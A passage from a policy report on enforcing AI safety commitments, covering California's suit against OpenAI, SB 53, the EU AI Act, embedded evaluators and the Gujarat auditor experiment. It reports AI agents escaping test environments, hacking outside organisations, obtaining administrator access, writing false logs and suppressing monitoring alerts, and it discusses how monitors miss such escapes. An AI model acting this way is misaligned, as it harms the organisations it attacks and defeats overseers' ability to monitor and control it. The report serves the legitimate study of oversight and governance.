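The state alleges that the agents also attacked OpenAI and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. If they had attacked only OpenAI, no outsider would have had a reason to investigate.

### Incidents that took longer to surface

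California alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If OpenAI first learned in mid-July that its agents had escaped, it did not notice the Australian access for at least two weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company had notified the organisations affected.

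Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that the announcement may have prompted them to search their records or publish what they already knew. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned tests dating back to April, in which its models had breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach about three months late. Google has also confirmed a breach during a test in May.

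Even after this, OpenAI had not made most of its known incidents public. By the time California sued, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told state investigators of more than 80. The higher figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not of successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have good reason not to describe a weakness before it is fixed. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies to any given incident.

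According to the state's account, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI's monitoring had apparently improved since July, but an alert did not yet stop the run.

### Why California's safety law did not apply

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of the companies' voluntary promises mandatory. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework and can be fined for violating it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

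The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis on the California Legislature's website. The smallest company subject to the fine takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Skipping a safety step that would delay a release by a week could therefore be profitable, even if the company were certain to be caught and fined.

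SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, so a loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents' false logs might seem to be deception of this kind, so the decision depended on how much extra risk officials thought the attack revealed.

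With a wider definition, California might have received reports on many of the other 80 incidents instead of having to demand the information later. It would not have made OpenAI disclose the July attack sooner, because OpenAI's announcement came well within 15 days of Hugging Face's announcement. The 15 days run from discovery, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains, so a company that doesn't notice an incident has nothing to report. A reporting duty alone therefore gives a developer little reason to improve its monitoring, and may even discourage it from doing so.

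Two other provisions could expose internal failures. Large developers must regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, though the public can't see it. The law also protects employees who assess critical safety risks and raise concerns, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the law passed.

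State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and lobbied against SB 53. In August it changed its position and asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI may want to prevent another attack, but the article quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules could burden smaller competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

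Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California still needed to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations for new safety standards and continuing oversight on 18 November, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Illinois's written requirements go further. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists a ban from January 2027 on material misrepresentations about whether a company follows its framework, and a 72-hour reporting deadline from 2028.

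### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court after an investigation that began in September. The suit relies on two general laws that long predate AI.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is that this conduct created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

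Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But California courts can count misleading communications separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. The size of any penalty could therefore depend more on how the court counts OpenAI's statements than on how many times its agents escaped. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company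 more than either sum.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that describe selected incidents only in general terms, and left detailed questions unanswered. No court has ruled on these claims.

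Some of the evidence Bonta cites came from OpenAI itself, including the figure of 80 and an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Using such disclosures as evidence gives developers a reason not to look for failures or publish them. A court could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, or by treating poor monitoring as misconduct in itself. The state takes the second approach in its complaint, where it objects that OpenAI missed the early signs.

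California also has a lot to lose from hurting its AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state's AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Brazil's similar dependence on farming has made enforcement there vulnerable to political pressure. California was still willing to sue, at least after an attack that made headlines.

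### Federal and European powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported an official's confirmation on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can treat a false public statement about safety as deception, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

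The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

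These powers can also help enforce promises that companies ignored after Seoul. Mistral AI missed the Seoul deadline without penalty, but it has signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for a safety framework. The code is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the Act in other ways, but the Act's duties are mandatory.

Whether the Act covers unreleased models is less certain, because its duties apply to models that developers place on the European market. OpenAI's July tests mainly involved an internal research model, which the company might argue the law does not cover.

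| Rule | What counts as a breach | Largest penalty | Effect on the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Failing to keep the company's promises | None | No body to rule on it |
| SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a framework, or to report a critical incident | $1 million per violation | Below the reporting threshold, according to the state |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus court orders | Suit pending |
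| US federal law on deceptive practices | Misleading the public, among others | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Industry-wide investigation |
| EU AI Act | Breaking duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Unclear for an unreleased model |

### Enforcing the law without enforcing Seoul

California could win its case without showing that OpenAI broke any summit promise, and the company may not have broken one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models rated High. Only models at the next level, Critical, also needed them during development. OpenAI did not say that a model might be Critical until August 2026, after the attack. If the models in the July test were only High, OpenAI could have followed its threshold rules and still lost control of hundreds of agents.

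General law can also penalise companies that have promised nothing. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Those suits are unrelated to the Seoul text and concern the design of a released product, which outsiders can examine.

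Laws against deception give voluntary promises some force, because they penalise companies whose conduct doesn't match what they tell the public. But a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. If it publishes a rule to test every model for hacking skills and then skips a test, a prosecutor can cite the rule. If it changes the rule to "may consider testing", skipping a test is much harder to challenge. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, which makes weakened commitments more visible but doesn't prevent them.

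A nuisance claim avoids this problem because it depends on harm, or the threat of it, and not on the company's wording, but it is much harder to bring without an incident. If a developer skips a safety test and no one is harmed, there is no victim to complain, so a prosecutor would have to learn of the skipped test from someone inside the company. Under the European rules, the Commission can in principle act against that developer before any harm occurs, provided it asks for the right documents and they are accurate.

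## Whether assessors inside AI companies can supply the missing evidence

If an AI company skips a safety test, outsiders will probably never know unless someone inside tells them. In 2026 a few companies began to admit independent evaluators to check for such lapses. In these embedded assessments, an evaluator gets access similar to an employee's to the company's internal systems, documents and staff, and usually works in its offices.

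Most earlier evaluators tested nearly finished models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded evaluations, so it is not a neutral judge. But OpenAI's tests in July mainly involved an internal research model, so a check before public release would have come too late.

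### What an assessor can see from inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, describes how assessors can compare evidence from a company's systems, staff and documents. Suppose a company claims to monitor 95% of what its AI agents do. The documents show how the company calculated the figure, and engineers can explain what activity the figure leaves out. The assessor can also start 200 harmless test agents in randomly chosen parts of the company's network. If the monitors record only 120 of them, the true figure is probably nearer 60%.

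METR, the evaluator behind the list of safety frameworks, tried this on a small scale at Anthropic in March 2026. One researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR wrote that another of the weaknesses would have been hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

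Assessors inside AI companies could find out much of what outsiders can't see about the Seoul commitments, such as how hard staff tried to bring out a model's abilities and whether executives followed the company's framework. They couldn't settle every dispute about whether a risk crossed a threshold.

### Five choices that decide what an assessment is worth

The failures an assessor can find depend on the scope of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Assessors could later check the security of model weights and other safety practices.

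Assessors need broad access because they can't list in advance everything they will need. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and requiring the company to explain any refusal. But an assessor working in the office will also overhear conversations and learn things that rivals would like to know. Company laptops, escorts, limits on copying and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor all reduce the risk of leaks. With a strict waiting period, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

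The length and timing of visits affect whether assessors see normal conditions. Suppose a company's safeguards work well for eight months of the year and badly for four. If the company chooses the dates, every visit may fall in a good month. A visit on a random date would have a one-in-three chance of finding the problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, as in some American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff on site at the largest banks. Assessors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings.

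What outsiders learn from a review depends on what assessors publish, which could be a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that the review took place, or nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with redactions for sensitive information but not for embarrassing findings. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets a company block publication. Suppose ten companies host reviews, four reviews go badly, and those four companies use the clause. Readers will see only the six good reports. Those who know that ten reviews took place can guess why four are missing, but to everyone else the whole industry will look safe.

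Finally, the assessor needs somewhere to take a serious finding that the company ignores. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with a named senior employee, then the board, and in exceptional cases a government body. METR's report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no such procedure. A board can order the company to act, but if it does nothing, only a government body could step in from outside. But companies may be less willing to volunteer if assessors can report them to government.

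### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters reporting carried by CNA, the negotiations were difficult, and both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open.

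On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement exists because the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors.

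Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter for paragraph IV. If lawyers advised executives on whether to release a model, the company might treat part of the record of that decision as privileged, and METR would have to reconstruct that part from other evidence.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anyone reading that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" therefore needs to know which tier each one is in.

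### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI tried out an embedded assessment before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers found weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose separately. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

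On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
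- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these tasks. None of them includes checking whether OpenAI followed its safety framework when deciding to train or release a model, which is the evidence missing for paragraph IV.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around claims that evaluators can verify or disprove. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a company can choose to agree only to claims it expects to survive testing. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this claim, but an assessor who finds none can't be sure that none occurred.

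Under its terms with Apollo Research, OpenAI may withhold information from the assessors for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which staff they can speak to, although the assessors may suggest names.

Apollo Research can't always publish even what approved employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that Apollo Research must either establish the finding independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

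| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six | Two | Six |
| Length | Ongoing | Three weeks | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal monitoring | Four claims about subversion |
| Staff | Employees encouraged to share information | Some technical staff | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Broad summary, with redactions not separately disclosed | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |

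### Objections to the programmes

Critics said OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise.

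Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and notes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet approved. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable and plausibly meets OpenAI's separate promise to the White House, but not Altman's.

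The rule about staff could cause the most trouble. If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved sees a manager cancel a safety test and approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. This is most likely to deter employees with something damaging to report. The engineer could still go to the state, since California protects some employees who raise safety concerns, but would have to know which law applies.

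Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticised Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He thinks Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades.

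A small team can estimate the rate of common failures quite well but can easily miss the rare ones that matter most. Suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen records of agent activity a day for 60 days, or 18,000 records out of 10 million. If agents misbehave in one record in 1,000, the team should find about 18 cases. If only ten of the 10 million records show a serious escape, the team has less than a 2% chance of reading any of them.

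Software can search all 10 million records, but it may be unreliable. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, up from the two that OpenAI first agreed to. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often missed key details or was overconfident.

In both programmes the company also chooses its evaluators. In an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, the AI Evaluator Forum called for safeguards against the pressure this puts on evaluators. In its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum asks that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, that their payment not depend on their findings, and that funding continue even if the findings are unflattering. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, which Apollo Research's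 terms don't guarantee.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

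The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They left about half under the existing system and randomly picked 233 for a new one with several changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians returned to the factory and repeated a random fifth of the auditor's measurements.
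4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The repeat measurements are a strong deterrent even though they cover only a fifth of the readings. If an auditor falsifies one reading, there is a 20% chance that technicians will check it. If he falsifies ten, the chance that they will check at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. When the researchers took their own measurements, the share was 59%, so the auditors had reported at most about one in eight violations. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing figures that would pass.

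Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the difference. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The researchers changed several things together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave factories reason to fear an honest report. Without that threat, more honest audits might have done little to reduce pollution.

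The comparison with AI is imperfect because Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms competing for small contracts, while METR is a non-profit with a reputation to protect. METR has said it took no payment from AI companies for past evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits. But an evaluator can also depend on a company for access. If METR publishes a harsh report and Anthropic declines to renew the arrangement, METR loses the work its researchers most want to do, and no other evaluator at Anthropic has the same rights.

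Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, and a second organisation could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests. Random assignment would be harder because so few organisations can do the work. Repeat tests would work better for some findings than for others. Two technicians at the same chimney should get similar readings, and two evaluators should agree on how many test agents a monitor missed, but the evaluators may not agree on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

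### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their programmes at any time. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised independent assessments of their safety controls. Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and the White House has given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

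An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by that date, but will find it harder to judge whether the auditor sees enough. OpenAI counts its November programme towards the accord, and Anthropic cites the accord in its announcement about METR, but the two companies offer very different access. If both arrangements qualify, a company could probably satisfy the accord with less access than either provides.

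Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. From 2028 they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements. Refusing will be illegal, so the audits should continue even after a change of chief executive or a bad report. An auditor could confirm that a framework exists and covers the required subjects, and look for evidence that the company followed it where the law requires it to.

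But the audit will compare the company with its own framework, so the company can make it easier to pass by writing vaguer rules. Companies also revise their frameworks often, so an annual auditor might have to judge one year's decisions against several versions. Because the company hires the auditor, the law appears to recreate Gujarat's old system unless the state controls who can be hired or repeats some of the checks.

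Making audits compulsory would remove one disadvantage of volunteering for them. Courts can sometimes force auditors to hand over their records, so a company that invites assessors may create evidence for a lawsuit that a rival avoids creating by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from admitting evaluators or giving them deep access. California's use of OpenAI's own disclosures in its suit makes the worry more plausible. If every large developer must be audited, none can avoid the risk by keeping assessors out.

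### Inspections across borders

National audits can't reassure a government that suspects another country's developers of cheating. Several proposals would extend inspection across borders, but they would check different things.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country has adequate rules for AI developers and enforces them. Other countries could refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified country or to sell it advanced chips. The inspectors would need fewer company secrets, because the country's own regulator would do the detailed checks on companies. But they could confirm only that the regulator was competent and active, so they might not notice if a government helped a favoured company evade its rules.

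A proposal by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would check the training runs themselves. It would work in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer keeps records of its training data, code and settings.
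3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows that the training it declared would produce those weights.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can hide a large number of them.

Inspectors can check a small sample of a developer's chips. If the developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To prevent the checks from exposing the training data, the developer could repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

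The scheme could confirm how much computing a run used and whether the developer declared it. It would miss dangerous models that need little computing and runs on untracked chips. It also depends on manufacturers changing their chips to record fingerprints securely.

Embedded assessors could check limits of this kind. Charnock and colleagues suggest using them to verify future agreements to slow development, such as caps on computing for training or on the use of AI to build better AI. A cap on computing would be much easier to judge than paragraph IV, because two assessors with the same records should reach nearly the same total. But an assessor inside one company can't rule out a project in a data centre that the company never mentioned, so inspectors would still need to track chips.

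International inspectors would face more suspicion than METR does at Anthropic, because some would come from rival states. Nuclear inspection rules reduce this problem by letting a state refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. Inspectors also normally go only to agreed points within declared sites. AI companies that now choose their evaluators might more readily accept a system that lets them refuse individual inspectors than one that assigns inspectors at random.

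| Arrangement | What it could confirm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | That a company hired an outside assessor | Whether the assessor saw enough |
| Illinois audits | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Certification of countries | That a national regulator does its job | Cheating that the regulator helps to hide |
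| Records on chips | The computing used in a declared run | Untracked chips and small, dangerous models |
| Assessors checking a cap | Whether one company's records fit the cap | Projects outside the sites they know about |

### Compared with the review of emissions inventories

Embedded assessors can investigate in much more depth than the experts who review national emissions. An assessor who doubts a developer's figure for monitoring can test the monitors, whereas the emissions reviewers don't recount a country's cattle. Assessors can also criticise a company's rules, but the reviewers aren't allowed to question how ambitious a country's target is.

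The Paris reviewers are better protected from the party they review than assessors inside AI companies are. The UN climate secretariat picks each team from a list of experts nominated by governments, and experts can't review their own country. A government can't replace a strict team with a friendlier one, and it would have to breach or leave the treaty to cut off review. OpenAI can let its agreement with Apollo Research lapse after four months without breaching the Seoul text.

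Reviewers of national emissions inventories apply the same IPCC guidelines to every country, while each AI evaluator designs its own tests to answer different questions. If METR found three serious weaknesses at Anthropic and Apollo Research found one at OpenAI, nobody could conclude that OpenAI is safer.

Readers of an emissions review can redo the sums from the published tables, so they don't have to trust the reviewers completely. But much of the evidence behind an embedded assessment will stay inside the company, and readers have to take the assessor's word for what it showed.
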